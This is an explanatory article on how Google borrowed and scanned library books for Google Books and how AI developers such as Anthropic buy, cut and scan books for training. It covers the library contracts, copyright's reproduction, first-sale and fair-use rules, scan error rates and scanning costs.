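# Borrowed and purchased books: Google Books' library scanning and the law on scanning books for AI training

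## The copies a scanning project makes and the rights that govern them

Companies that build AI language models train them on enormous quantities of text, and they value books highly because books are long, edited and full of facts. A company that lacks a digital text of a book can make one by scanning a printed copy. After training a model on that text, it holds the paper book, the scan and further copies made for training. Which of these may it keep, give away or destroy, and does it matter whether it borrowed or bought the book?

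For its Library Project, Google borrowed books from libraries at Michigan, Harvard, Stanford and Oxford and from the New York Public Library, scanned them whole and returned them. The project is part of Google Books, which also has a separate Partner Program that takes books from publishers and authors. Google Books shows searchers a few sentences around the search term if a book is still under copyright, and the whole text if it is not.

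Anthropic, the developer of the AI model Claude, spent many millions of dollars on millions of printed books, often second-hand. Its contractors cut off the bindings, scanned the loose pages and threw the paper away.

### The copies that one book gives rise to

Judge William Alsup's *Order on Fair Use* (2025) describes a book's path through Anthropic's systems. He issued it in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, in a suit that three authors brought against the company. Between them, Anthropic's process and Google's Library Project involve four kinds of copy.

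- **The source copy** is the paper book from which the developer makes the scan. It is a borrowed copy if it belongs to a library and must go back there, and a purchased copy if the developer has bought it.
- **The scan** is the digital file: images of the pages, together with text that a machine can read. Anthropic got one PDF for each printed book and filed it in what its staff called a "research library", with a catalogue of its own. Google made both full-image and text-only versions and put them to different uses.
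- **The training copies** come next, though only for the books that engineers pick for a particular model. At Anthropic the engineers copied the chosen file into a working set, stripped out page numbers and repeated headers to make a cleaned copy, and converted the cleaned text into "tokens", short runs of characters that each have a number. They then copied the tokenized version over and over while the model trained. Anthropic conceded that it could not practicably even estimate how many copies of each work this made.
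- **Whatever the trained model retains** may be a copy as well. This is the disputed one.

Scanning contractors may also make their own copies, a point that neither side raised in the Anthropic case. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 3*, a 2025 report on training, says that developers usually move a dataset to faster storage before training, and that the computer then briefly holds passages while feeding them to the model in batches. Whether these brief copies count in law depends on how long they last, which varies with the hardware and software.

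The dispute over the model concerns its weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that determine what the model writes. Defendants in copyright suits describe the weights as mere statistics about language, while plaintiffs describe them as a warehouse of stolen books. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, tested 14 models whose weights anyone can download on 200 books from Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000. They took 50 tokens from a book, calculated the probability that the model would continue with exactly the next 50, then moved ten characters along and repeated this to the end of the book. They counted a passage as memorized if that probability was at least one in a thousand. To reach that threshold, a model has to give each successive token a probability of about 87 percent on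 average, which it almost never does for a text it has not memorized.

Most of the models had memorized little or nothing of most of the books. Llama 3.1 70B, a model from Meta, had memorized *1984* and *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* almost entirely, and when the researchers gave it the first few words of *Harry Potter* it produced nearly the whole novel. So nobody can say in general whether "the model" contains "the books". It depends on the model and on the book, and Claude, whose weights are not public, was not among the models in the test. (Judge Alsup simply assumed, in the authors' favour, that Anthropic's models held compressed copies.)

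The law on this point is also unsettled. The U.S. Copyright Office thinks weights can infringe where the model has retained a substantial amount of an author's protected expression. Lemley and Cooper (2026), in *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models*, expect American courts to be more practical and find a copy of a work in a model only where the work is easy to extract. Lemley has previously represented Anthropic in the authors' suit, though the prediction does not obviously favor either side, and both writers call the likely outcome unsatisfying as policy. When they wrote, no American court had decided the question, and a German and an English court had just reached opposite answers. The question matters for the developer's choices because, if a model does contain a copy, deleting the scan leaves that copy in place, and everyone who downloads the weights makes another.

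### Who owns the paper and who owns the text

Under 17 U.S.C. § 202, selling a book does not by itself transfer any right in the work, and selling the copyright does not transfer the book. When Google borrows a library's books to scan, the library still owns them, and Google holds them temporarily under its contract with that library. Anthropic owns the books it buys to scan. Neither company owns the copyright, which stays with the author or publisher until it expires.

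What the copyright owner has is a set of exclusive rights. Under the U.S. Code's *Title 17—Copyrights § 106*, only that owner may do certain things with the work or authorize other people to do them. Three of those rights bear on scanning:

- to reproduce the work in copies;
- to prepare "derivative works", meaning adaptations such as translations, abridgments and film versions;
- to distribute copies to the public, whether by selling them, giving them away, renting them out or lending them.

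Each right can be infringed on its own. The House committee that reported on the 1976 Copyright Act gave the example of a printer who infringes by reproducing copies without selling any. Similarly, a developer that keeps every scan on its own servers has reproduced the books even though it has distributed nothing.

The reproduction right also applies to digital copies. It covers any object that holds the work in a stable form from which people can perceive it, "either directly or with the aid of a machine or device", so a PDF counts as much as a photocopy. The U.S. Copyright Office counts every download, transfer between storage systems and conversion to another format as a reproduction. Some developers also abridge or rewrite texts while preparing a dataset, and the Office thinks this may involve the adaptation right. A detailed commentary on a book would normally not infringe that right,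 since a derivative work has to incorporate some portion of the original.

Scanning a copyrighted book is on its face an infringement, no matter who owns the physical copy, unless the developer has a licence or an exception applies. Some companies and groups told the Copyright Office that developers may discard the data after training. The Office answered that this does not affect the analysis, because making the copy is itself the infringement.

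### Public domain and fair use

Anyone may copy, adapt or sell a work in the public domain, meaning one whose copyright has expired or never existed, without relying on a copyright exception. Jenkins and Boyle, in *Public Domain Day 2026*, record that works from 1930 entered the American public domain on 1 January 2026. Works from 1931 follow on 1 January 2027, according to The Public Domain Review's *What Will Enter the Public Domain in 2027?*, so in December 2026 the cutoff is still publication before 1931. Older descriptions of Google Books give 1922 as the last public domain year, which was correct when Google wrote them. Books that the U.S. government itself wrote are in the public domain whatever their date.

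Anyone may copy and publish a book in the public domain, but each physical copy still belongs to its owner. A borrower may publish every page of a library's 1890 atlas online but must still return the atlas.

For books under copyright, the exception that matters most is fair use, which Congress set out in § 107 of the Copyright Act. It permits some copying without the owner's consent. Congress named criticism, comment, news reporting, teaching, scholarship and research as examples, and told courts to weigh four factors, which the U.S. Copyright Office's *More Information on Fair Use* explains in plain terms:

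1. The purpose and character of the use, including whether it is commercial. Courts look more kindly on nonprofit and educational uses, though not automatically, and on "transformative" ones.
2. The nature of the work. A novel gets stronger protection than a technical article, and an unpublished work stronger protection than a published one.
3. The amount used, in quantity and in importance. Courts have sometimes accepted the copying of a whole work, and have sometimes rejected the copying of a small part because it was the "heart" of the work.
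4. The effect on the market for the work, now and in future, including the harm that would follow if the use became widespread.

There is no formula, and no number of words or pages that is always safe.

The Copyright Office describes a transformative use as one that adds something new, with a further purpose or a different character, and does not substitute for the original. Suppose someone photocopies a novel. If they read the photocopy instead of buying the book, the copy has the same purpose as the book. If they use it to compile an index of every page on which a character appears, the copy has a different purpose, and nobody who wanted to read the novel would take the index instead.

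Transformative use matters a great deal in scanning cases because the second and third fair use factors, the nature of the work and the amount copied, initially weigh against the scanner. The scanner copies entire books, many of them novels. Its defence has to rest mostly on having a different purpose and not harming sales.

The party that claims fair use has to prove it. Courts judge each use separately, so a finding that the training copies are fair does not settle whether the scan is fair. In his order, Judge Alsup treated the scan in Anthropic's research library and the training copies made from it as separate uses, each needing its own justification.

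### First sale

In American law, the first-sale doctrine limits the copyright owner's right to distribute copies, which is why a second-hand bookshop can sell books without asking authors for permission. Subsection (a) of the U.S. Code's *Title 17—Copyrights § 109* (2021) allows "the owner of a particular copy or phonorecord lawfully made under this title" to "sell or otherwise dispose of the possession of that copy" without the copyright owner's authority. A phonorecord is a sound recording in physical form.

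The House committee read "dispose" broadly. Once the copyright owner has parted with a copy, the distribution right has no effect on a later owner who wants to transfer it to someone else "or to destroy it". Anthropic relied on this rule, which allowed dealers to sell the company used books without paying the authors and allowed the company to discard the paper.

This gives a borrower no rights of its own, because it possesses the book but does not own it. The committee stated that a person who merely holds a copy through "rental, lease, loan, or bailment" (bailment is leaving goods in someone's care) has no privilege to dispose of it. Subsection (d) repeats the point for people who have a copy on loan from the copyright owner. A library usually does not own the copyright in its books, so the word "owner" in subsection (a) is what excludes a person who borrows from one.

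However, subsection (a) also covers "any person authorized by such owner". A library may sell or pulp its own duplicates, and it could let Google do so on its behalf, but only as far as the library permits. The same rule allows a library to lend a book it owns on whatever conditions it likes, so it doesn't need the author's consent to hand a volume to Google.

Section 106 does not give copyright owners a right to stop people destroying books. A borrower that shredded a library's novel would be liable to the library for damaging its property and breaking the terms of the loan, but the novelist would have no copyright claim over the shredding.

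First sale also covers only the physical copy. Section 109(a) limits the distribution right in § 106(3) but not the reproduction right in § 106(1). The buyer of a paperback may resell, lend or destroy it, but has no more right to photocopy it than a non-owner has. Buying a book therefore gives Anthropic rights over the paper copy but does not by itself license a scan, for which Anthropic, like Google, needs fair use. The difference between borrowing and buying matters again in the fair use analysis, where courts have had to consider whether owning the paper copy makes the scan easier to defend.

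Sellers can still attach conditions to a book by contract, but a buyer who violates them breaches the contract and does not infringe copyright. The privilege covers only lawfully made copies, which excludes digital books downloaded from pirate sites. Anthropic had downloaded more than seven million of these before it began buying books. The House committee wanted whoever claims the privilege to bear the burden of proof, since that person is best placed to know where a copy came from. A company with millions of second-hand books therefore has good reason to keep its receipts.

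## How Google borrowed library books

Google bought a few books at the start. According to its history of the project, a team member went to a charity book fair in Phoenix, Arizona, in 2003 to buy books for testing non-destructive scanning. Google borrowed the books for its index from research libraries, under contracts whose terms varied by library.

### The libraries and the volumes

Larry Page, a Google co-founder and University of Michigan graduate, heard in 2002 that the university library would need about 1,000 years to scan its seven million volumes. He told the university's president that Google could help do it in six.

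In December 2004 Google announced the Library Project with five partners: Harvard, Michigan, Stanford, Oxford and the New York Public Library. Google put their combined collections at more than 15 million volumes, but not every library offered its whole collection. Michigan planned to have nearly seven million volumes scanned, most of its bound print collection, according to the University of Michigan Library's *UM Library/Google Digitization Partnership FAQ* (2005). Oxford offered its 19th-century public domain books, which numbered more than a million. Google scanned 891,164 volumes at Harvard between 2004 and 2009, according to the library's blog, cited in Price (2020), *Harvard Library Shares "Google Books 2020 Update"*.

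By December 2007 the project had 28 partner libraries. In March 2012 Google put its total at more than 20 million books, but librarians told the Chronicle of Higher Education that the company was quietly slowing down (Price, 2012, *Google Begins to Scale Back Its Scanning of Books From University Libraries*). The University of California joined in August 2006 and committed 2.5 million volumes. By 2014 one of its storage facilities alone had sent three million, according to the California Digital Library's *Mass Digitization History*. UC San Diego Library sent over 470,000 volumes between 2008 and 2011, rejoined in 2017, sent another 111,000 and finished in 2023.

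Penn Libraries, which finalized its own agreement in the fall of 2025, gives the latest total as more than 40 million volumes in over 500 languages, from 70 partner libraries. The University of Delaware Library (2026) repeated the 40 million figure when it joined in July. Ohio University (2026) describes the 40 million as all of Google Books, to which the Library Project has "significantly contributed", so the figure may include books that came from publishers.

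New partners send books that Google has picked because it lacks them. Google identified several hundred thousand such volumes at Ohio University, which will ship them between July 2026 and June 2029. Penn is starting with 350,000 items and Delaware with more than 100,000. Eunews (2024) reported that the Royal Library of Belgium had agreed to supply 30,000 to 40,000 books a year for three years. This practice dates to at least 2008, when Indiana University worked from a list of titles that Google had not yet earmarked at any other library.

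### Borrowing a book under the Michigan agreement

The University of Michigan published its June 2005 contract with Google, the *Cooperative Agreement*, which shows how a loan worked from start to finish.

Clause 1.1 made the library's print books and journals available to Google, except for special collections, where a library typically keeps its rare books and manuscripts. The library also held back very large and unbound items. Google chose what it wanted from the rest and, under clause 12.1, did not have to scan anything. The two sides recorded the timetable and handling instructions for each batch on a form. The library started with the 2.5 million volumes in its Buhr Shelving Facility.

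Under clause 2.2, the university then made any repairs it thought a book needed and handed books over as it finished them.

Google could scan the books on campus, if the university found room, or take them to its own buildings with the university's permission. Under clause 2.3.1, Google bore "all risk of loss, damage, or destruction" for the books it took away, from the moment it accepted them until it returned them to university premises, and it had to carry insurance. It had to transport and store them in conditions that were reasonably clean, dry and cool, free from insects, protected from fire and secure against theft. The university supplied an itemized list of the books and a good-faith estimate of their value for the insurance. Books that Google scanned on site at Buhr had the same insurance protection.

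Google decided how to scan the books, subject to any handling rules on the form. The university checked samples of the files and could stop new work if their quality persistently fell below the agreed standard.

Under clause 2.6, Google had three weeks to return the books, unless the form or a later agreement set another period. If Google asked for longer and the university refused, Google still had to return the books by the original date. The library told its readers to expect a book to be gone for only a few days.

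Under clause 2.7, if Google damaged a book through negligence, it had to pay to restore the book to the condition in which it had arrived, and the university's own conservators had to do or manage the work. That clause did not cover a book ruined without negligence, in a flood for example, but clause 2.3.1 still put the risk on Google. It is less clear how much Google would have owed in that case, because section 11 capped each party's liability at the fees the other had spent by the date of the claim, and the exceptions to the cap did not include damage to the paper books. Michigan paid Google nothing for the scanning, so on a literal reading the cap could have been very low.

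Clauses 3.1 and 3.2 divided the costs. Michigan paid most of its own staff, including those who managed the project, and covered the bandwidth and storage it needed to receive its files. Google paid for its own staff, the equipment, the transport and any premises that Michigan could not provide. It also paid the people who pulled books from the shelves and put them back, though later contracts moved that cost to the libraries.

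The agreement produced two scans of each book, one for Google and one for Michigan. Under clause 2.5, Google normally had thirty days to deliver Michigan's scan, which consisted of page images, machine-readable text, and enough information to match the files to a title and put the pages in order. As between the two, each owned its own scan. In effect, Google gave Michigan its scan in exchange for the loan, whereas Anthropic bought its books and did not owe anyone a scan.

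### Who answered for copyright

Michigan let Google scan books that were still under copyright, so the contract had to settle who was responsible for copyright compliance. Under clause 4.2, the university told Google which books were in the public domain, as far as it knew. Google remained responsible for making sure that copyright holders or the law permitted its scanning and its use of its own scan. Clause 3.2 also required Google to pay the cost of resolving copyright issues over its scan.

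Clause 10 backed this up with indemnities, meaning promises to cover the other party's legal costs and damages. Google promised to defend the university against any claim that the project infringed copyright, including a claim about the university's receipt of its scan. The promise did not cover the university's use or distribution of its scan, for which the university had to defend Google.

These clauses bound only the two parties, so an author could still sue the library, and Google's indemnity would only decide who paid. When the University of Minnesota joined, its librarian, Wendy Lougee, was confident that any legal recourse would be against Google and not the universities, MPR News reported in *U of M teams with Google to put books online*. But in 2011 the Authors Guild, which had been suing Google since 2005, also sued HathiTrust, the shared digital archive that holds many of the libraries'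 scans.

### How later contracts differed

California's agreement came a year after Michigan's and was more favourable to the university in some respects. Google had to return books to the shelf within 15 days and replace any it damaged, and the university would supply 600 volumes a day at first and later 3,000, according to Hurst Associates' *Agreement between California Digital Library and Google* (2006), which relays a Chronicle of Higher Education report on the contract. The librarian Karen Coyle compared the two contracts in *The dotted line* (2006). She found that California would receive "image coordinates", the data that locate each word on a page so that software can highlight it, but only as long as it kept up the supply of books. Michigan's files had come without them. She also found that California had given up Michigan's power to halt work over bad scans. It could sample up to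 250 books a month but had no stated remedy if the scans were poor.

Other universities took on more of the work. The University of Wisconsin-Madison's *Cooperative Agreement* with Google committed at least 500,000 volumes and required the university to pay for pulling, reshelving and barcoding them. If the scanning took place in a facility Wisconsin provided, the university also paid to move the books there and back. Google had to return the books when it finished, but the agreement set no default deadline.

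The largest deal was the 2007 contract with the Committee on Institutional Cooperation, a consortium of the Big Ten universities and the University of Chicago. Its *Cooperative Agreement* with Google required the universities together to make at least 10 million volumes available and gave Google the final say over which to scan. The consortium, now called the Big Ten Academic Alliance, therefore described the project as covering "up to 10 million volumes" in its *CIC-Google FAQ*. These were in addition to the books Google was already scanning at Michigan and Wisconsin under earlier agreements, which stayed in place.

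The terms for the paper books were weaker than Michigan's:

- The universities paid to find, pull, barcode and reshelve the books.
- The contract had no three-week default for returning them. The plan for each batch set the time.
- Google still carried the risk of loss, but owed no more than $1,000 for any one text and $1 million for any one incident.
- Google owed fragile books no special care unless a university had warned it about them and it had decided to go ahead.

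The limit per incident could matter more than the limit per text. If a fire destroyed a shipment of 5,000 volumes, the $1 million limit would come to $200 a book, which is probably enough for an ordinary monograph but not for a scarce one.

The contract also let copyright owners ask Google not to scan a book, or to stop using an existing scan. Google had to comply promptly once it had established that the person had authority to ask. Google held the universities' scans of books under copyright in escrow, releasing them only when certain conditions were met, such as the copyright expiring.

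Princeton, the twelfth library to join, avoided the copyright question by lending only public domain books, about one million in all. According to The Daily Princetonian's *University Library joins Google Book Search*, library staff chose the books, made sure they were sound enough to scan and checked them out to Google in the ordinary circulation system. Google's trucks then took them away for some weeks. Harvard, Oxford and Stanford had set the same limit at that time, while Michigan, California, Virginia and Texas allowed Google to scan copyrighted books.

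Google and the University of Michigan's *Amendment to Cooperative Agreement* (2009), which took effect on 19 May 2009, dropped the exclusion of special collections and opened the university's entire print collection, on all its campuses, to Google. It also allowed Google to combine pages from several libraries' copies of a book into one scan, provided that it recorded where the pages came from. If Google had scanned enough of Michigan's collection, it had to give Michigan scans of public domain books that Michigan owned but that Google had scanned elsewhere.

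Much of the rest of the amendment depended on a settlement that Google had reached with authors and publishers in 2008. Michigan was to have up to 25 years of free access to a subscription database of the scanned books. A federal judge rejected the settlement in 2011, so those parts never came into operation.

In practice, loans have often run longer than Michigan's three weeks. University of Colorado Libraries' *University Libraries digitizes thousands of books for Google Books project* (2024) gives a loan period of about two months. Getting the books back can matter, as it did with a Victorian periodical that Colorado had sent for scanning. A professor at Brown University came across it and asked about it, and the library then discovered that the volume had belonged to the periodical's editors, who had written notes in the margins. The library moved it to its rare books collection.

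### What the libraries gained

The libraries got scanning they could not have afforded themselves. Minnesota's provost, Tom Sullivan, estimated that the university would have to spend about $60 million to scan around a million of its six million items alone. Under the agreement, Minnesota paid only for the staff time to pack and reshelve the books, which officials put at less than $150,000 a year. That comes to under $900,000 over the six-year contract, or less than a dollar a book.

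Other libraries made similar estimates. Before Google's project began, the Big Ten universities had estimated a cost of about $100 a volume. Colorado estimated its saving at $9 million on 92,000 items, or just under $100 each. Michigan had been scanning about 5,000 volumes a year. At that rate, its seven million volumes would have taken 1,400 years, and the library estimated that scanning them on its own would cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Google spent "hundreds of millions of dollars" on scanning, according to Roberts (2017), in *Why Google Books Deserves Better Than These Obituaries*.

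The $60 million is best read as a replacement cost, the price of a project Minnesota was never going to buy, so it overstates what the scans were worth to the university. Minnesota also had to wait for its scans of copyrighted books because the Big Ten contract it had signed placed them in escrow. Google paid the universities no money.

Lending also took more work than the dollar figures show. According to Galter Library, Northwestern University's medical library, its staff spent six months on the project and reviewed, checked out, packed and reshelved roughly four times as many items as normally circulate in a year. Delaware is paying for its three years out of special project funds and endowment income.

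The libraries' lasting gain has been their own set of scans. Michigan wanted its own because Google's mission was subject to market pressures and a library has a permanent duty to its books. The partner libraries began pooling their scans in HathiTrust in 2008. EdSurge reported in *What Happened to Google's Effort to Scan Millions of University Library Books?* (2017) that HathiTrust held more than 15.7 million volumes, about 95 percent of them scanned by Google. It now has more than 19 million.

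### Objections to the secrecy and the terms

Most of the early contracts were confidential. In August 2006 only Michigan's and California's were public, and California released its contract after pressure from the Chronicle of Higher Education and others, according to the Institute for the Future of the Book's *showtiming our libraries*. Wisconsin's contract placed even its own "existence and content" under a non-disclosure agreement. The parties to the Big Ten contract, by contrast, agreed in advance to publish it at a time to be settled between them. The British Library, which had agreed to let Google scan 250,000 out-of-copyright books, released its contract only after a campaigner at the Open Rights Group filed a freedom of information request, as Price (2011) reports in *Full Text of the British Library's Digitization Contract With Google*.

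The secrecy made it harder for libraries to negotiate with Google. Coyle thought that California had learned from earlier partners' experience and negotiated for more, which is much easier when the earlier contract is public. Michigan said that a public university should be open about such partnerships, and persuaded Google to agree to a release date.

Critics also objected to the terms. Brewster Kahle, who led a rival scanning effort called the Open Content Alliance, complained that the country was getting "a private library system controlled by a single corporation". He was referring to clauses that limited what California could do with its scans and made it hard to pool them with other libraries' scans.

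The contracts were not exclusive, so a library could lend the same books to someone else. California did, as a founding member of Kahle's alliance. But Microsoft stopped funding the alliance's scanning in 2008, and California stopped taking part in 2009 for lack of money. Google's dominance came more from its budget than from any exclusive deal with the libraries. This doesn't fully answer Kahle's complaint, because a library that disliked the limits on its Google scans would have had to pay for a second set. HathiTrust showed that libraries could pool the scans, which answered part of the complaint, though limits on their use remained.

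### The Partner Program

In October 2004, two months before it announced the Library Project, Google announced the Partner Program at the Frankfurt Book Fair. The program, then called Google Print, took books from publishers and authors. Cambridge University Press, Penguin, McGraw-Hill and Springer were among the first publishers to join. By December 2007 the program had more than 10,000 publishers and authors from over 100 countries.

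A publisher or author who joins sends Google a digital file or a physical copy. Those who have neither can ask Google to scan a library's copy. According to Google's help page, the company first verifies that the person holds the rights, then looks for a partner library that has the book and asks whether it is available. The library may keep a copy of the scan, as with any other book it lends Google. If Google has already scanned a library's copy, readers can still find that scan alongside the publisher's version.

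In the Library Project, the library that owns the physical book agrees to the copying, and under contracts like the Big Ten's, a copyright owner who objects has to ask Google to stop. In the Partner Program, the copyright owner has agreed from the start, so Google doesn't need fair use for whatever that agreement covers. Google can also show readers more than a few lines, up to whole pages or the full book if the copyright owner allows it.

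## Scanning books that must be returned and books that need not be

Scanners work best on flat, loose sheets. The pages of an open book curve toward the spine, so a plain photograph shows bent lines of type that text-recognition software struggles to read. Anthropic's contractors cut off the spines so the pages would lie flat. Google had promised to return the libraries' books, so its operators photographed the curved pages and its software then flattened the images.

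### Photographing a bound book

According to the University of Michigan Library, Google allowed no visitors to its scanning facility because it considered the hardware and software proprietary. Its patents are therefore the best public guide to the process, though they describe what its engineers designed, which may differ from what its operators used every day.

Google filed one of them, *Detection of grooves in scanned images*, in September 2004, three months before it announced the Library Project. In this design the book lies open on a platform while two high-definition cameras photograph its pages. A projector shines infrared light through a mask to cast a maze-like pattern on the paper, and an infrared camera with several lenses records the pattern from slightly different angles. Because the distances between the lenses are known, software can compare the views to calculate the height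 of each point on the page.

The software then has to find the gutter. It takes the height of a point, z₀, and the heights of its neighbours to the left and right, z₋₁ and z₁, and calculates a score:

(z₁ − z₀) + (z₋₁ − z₀)

A point two millimetres lower than both neighbours scores 4. A point on the flat platform scores about zero, and one on the crest of a page scores below zero. The software looks for the line across the book with the highest total score, favouring lines near the middle, where operators normally put the gutter. It starts with a coarse grid of points and repeats the search on finer grids around the best candidates.

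Once the software has the gutter and the height map, it can "de-warp" the photographs, recalculating them as if the page had been flat. In 2010, Saric, a Google inventor, applied for a patent on using such a three-dimensional model to de-warp one page or both facing pages. Text recognition then produces a searchable version, which Google stores with the images.

A person still has to turn every page and tell the machine to photograph it. Google hired the operators itself. Michigan received most pages as black-and-white images at 600 dots per inch, and pages with significant illustrations at 300.

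Google said its scanning would not harm the books and that it would refuse any book a partner library thought too fragile. The policy protected fragile books but excluded some that most needed a digital copy. Michigan expected its own preservation staff to concentrate on those, along with rare books and others that did not suit Google's machines.

### Errors in Google's scans

In 2007 a writer for the American Historical Association downloaded 36 books from Google and found basic scanning errors in 19 of them. The writer called this check neither scientific nor comprehensive. *An Assessment of the Legibility of Google Books* (James, 2010) reviewed 2,500 pages from 50 randomly selected books and found that fewer than 1 percent had errors that affected legibility.

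The two results are compatible, because one counts books and the other counts pages. A book of 260 pages with an error rate of 1 percent has two or three bad pages. McEathron, in *An Assessment of Image Quality in Geology Works*, examined a random sample of 180 geology works from HathiTrust, the libraries' shared archive, where most of the scans are Google's. Only 2.5 percent of the 47,287 pages had errors, but 63 percent of the works had at least one. If the errors had been spread evenly, nearly every work would have had some, but more than a third had none and the rest averaged about ten bad pages each, which suggests that something went wrong with particular books or scanning sessions.

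Paul Conway's group at the University of Michigan ran a much larger study. The researchers defined eleven types of error and a six-point scale for how much each one interfered with reading (Conway 2012, *How bad is it?*). Trained coders then applied the scale to 356,217 page images (Conway and Bronicki 2012, *Error Metrics for Large-Scale Digitization*). Conway's *Preserving Imperfection* (2013), which covers a population of about 1.25 million volumes, concludes that imperfection is "nearly ubiquitous" in Google Books. This does not contradict James, because a page can have a visible flaw and still be readable.

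For AI training, errors in the recognized text matter more than flaws in the image, since a language model trains on the text. Schmidt's *OCR failures in 2016* examined 28,075 HathiTrust books from before 1922. Only about three in four of the books in Arabic, Chinese, Greek or Hebrew were recognized mostly in the right script. If much of a book was sideways, the software sometimes read even the upright pages as Arabic.

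Other scanners have this problem too. Free Government Information, a site about access to government documents, describes a test of 256,416 HathiTrust volumes that Google did not scan. The researchers compared the recognized text with a dictionary and found errors in 85 percent of the volumes and on 11 percent of the pages, with an average of 156 errors per volume.

Catalogue data was worse than the page images. In a separate study of 400 randomly selected Google Books records, James found that 36 percent had mistakes in the author, title, publisher or year. A wrong year can have legal consequences, because a 1950 novel catalogued as 1905 appears to be in the public domain.

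HathiTrust relies on its users to report bad pages and tries to fix them. Outsiders cannot check Anthropic's scans this way because the company does not share them.

### How Anthropic bought and cut its books

Anthropic began with pirated copies of books. According to the June 2025 order of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the company became convinced as it trained successive models that books were the most cost-effective way to build a first-rate one, but it also became "not so gung ho about" using pirated books "for legal reasons". In February 2024 it hired Tom Turvey, the former head of partnerships for Google's book-scanning project, to get "all the books in the world" with as little "legal/practice/business slog" as possible.

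That spring Turvey sent an email or two to major publishers to ask about licensing books for AI training, then let the conversations lapse. Judge Alsup thought Turvey might have reached agreements if he had continued them, since another large technology company soon made such a deal with a major publisher.

Turvey's team wrote instead to large book distributors and retailers about buying printed copies in bulk. The copies they bought were mostly used, according to the US Copyright Office's case summary, *Bartz v. Anthropic PBC* (2025). Anthropic's service providers trimmed the cut pages to size before scanning them, and also scanned the front and back covers of paperbacks. The purchases included all nine books over which the three authors were suing. Anthropic trained two models on different subsets of the scanned books, each only a fraction of the total.

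In January 2026, the court unsealed documents from the case and the Washington Post reported on them. An internal planning document described a programme codenamed Project Panama, which aimed "to destructively scan all the books in the world", and included the sentence "We don't want it to be known that we are working on this." According to *Project Panama* (Saueurs, 2026), Anthropic bought tens of thousands of books at a time from sellers including Better World Books and the British company World of Books. A vendor cut off the spines with a hydraulic machine and scanned the pages on industrial equipment, and the paper went to recycling plants. Saueurs dates the unsealing to late July, but that is when the story spread again on social media.

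Anthropic wanted a contractor that could scan between 500,000 and two million books in six months, Saueurs reports. That is 3,800 to 15,400 books per working day. California's contract with Google peaked at 3,000 a day.

Anthropic told the court that its scanned-books dataset had cost tens of millions of dollars and was "available to no other AI company in the world", according to Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Bartz v. Anthropic parties fight over production of datasets spreadsheet* (2025). That is more than the "many millions of dollars" in the order. Anthropic made the claim in a letter about whether it had to hand over the dataset to the authors' lawyers, which it was trying to avoid, so it had a reason to stress the dataset's value. The figure appears to cover both buying and scanning, whereas Novara Media's *AI Firms Are Buying up Old Books, Then Scanning and Destroying Them* gives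 tens of millions as the cost of acquiring the books.

### Amazon and the unidentified buyers

Amazon also cuts up and scans books. In July 2026 a bookseller received an order for around 1,000 books through Biblio, an online marketplace that hides the buyer's identity. The bookseller agreed to put a tracking device in one for the technology news site 404 Media. Maiberg (2026) reports in *We Tracked a Shipment of Rare Books* that the book flew from California to Milwaukee, sat for about two weeks in a distributor's warehouse in Wisconsin and then went by road to an Amazon building in Las Vegas.

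An anonymous employee described the work in 404 Media's *Inside the Warehouse Where Amazon Scans and Destroys Books for AI Training*. Staff unpack the books and scan their barcodes to weed out duplicates and unwanted titles. At each cutting machine, a worker slides a book under a safety cover and presses a button to cut off the spine. Carts carry the loose pages, with each book apparently separated by pieces of cardboard, to 20 or 25 scanners that riffle through them like cash-counting machines. Workers then tip the pages into large boxes, where they get mixed. Some of the books were new and sealed. Others looked like library discards, and many were in German, Russian or Japanese.

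The evidence for the cutting is good, because the interview matches the tracking data and other employees' online posts. The evidence that the scans are for AI training is less direct. Staff at first heard that the scans were for Kindle e-readers, but the interviewed employee did not believe this. Amazon said only that it buys books "to help develop and improve the products and services our customers use".

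Other buyers are harder to identify. *This Dutch bookseller thought a request for 3,000 copies was 'spam'* (Sataua, 2026) reports that an organisation called 2077AI asked Pieter de Vries, a Dutch antiquarian bookseller, for 3,001 titles to be shipped to China. Most were academic books from 2020 and 2021. The email did not mention AI, and 2077AI did not answer Sataua's questions. Zoom Books, a Canadian company that German and Swiss media linked to similar bulk orders, said the orders were part of its normal recycling and trading business. Two Irish booksellers also received large orders for books on unrelated subjects from buyers who did not haggle, according to *Destructive scanning and the 'fair use' doctrine* (Hyland, 2026). Such orders are consistent with AI training but don't prove that the books were bought for it.

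ISBNdb, a company that sells data about books, put up a web page offering to supply AI developers with between 1,000 and a million printed books. After 404 Media wrote about the page, ISBNdb took it down and said that it had been "a test of market interest" and that the company had never bought, scanned or sold a book. So there is firm evidence for two developers, Anthropic and Amazon, and only suspicion about the rest.

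Anthropic told Sataua that it buys books through regular commercial markets and that none of its programmes acquires or destroys rare or antiquarian books.

### What a million books would take

The HathiTrust volumes in the text-recognition test averaged about 270 pages, so a million books of that length have 270 million pages. Hyland puts industrial scanners at 80 to 120 pages a minute. At that speed, a million cut books need between 37,500 and 56,250 hours of scanning. (If the rating counts sheets, each with two printed sides, the time halves.)

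No comparable speed is public for Google's operators, so the figure for bound books assumes that an operator needs five seconds to turn a leaf, position the book and take the photographs. At two pages per turn, that is 24 pages a minute, or 187,500 hours for a million books. Google's plan to scan Michigan's seven million volumes in about six years implies a million every ten months, so the table uses ten months of single eight-hour shifts for both methods. It also assumes that cutting takes one person a minute per book.

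| | Cut books, fed by machine | Bound books, turned by hand |
|---|---|---|
| Pages per minute at each station | 80 to 120 | 24 (assumed) |
| Hours of scanning | 37,500 to 56,250 | 187,500 |
| Scanning stations needed | 22 to 34 | about 110 |
| People cutting | about 10 | none |
| Cost of a million books | under $50 million, including the books | $10 million to $45 million at Google's apparent rate, with the books on loan |

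Amazon's 20 to 25 scanners are therefore about enough to scan a million books in ten months on one shift. To scan two million in six months, the top of the range in Project Panama, a vendor would need roughly 75 to 110 scanners, or fewer running day and night. Scanning by turning pages can meet either schedule, but it takes far more people.

These costs are rough estimates. Anthropic spent tens of millions of dollars on millions of books. That is less than $100 million for at least two million books, or under $50 a book and possibly far less. Google's rate comes from dividing its "hundreds of millions of dollars" by the 20 million books it had scanned by 2012. Google had scanned more by the time that spending estimate appeared, so the true rate may be lower, though it also spent the money earlier, when a dollar bought more. Libraries had expected to pay $60 to $100 a book to do the work themselves.

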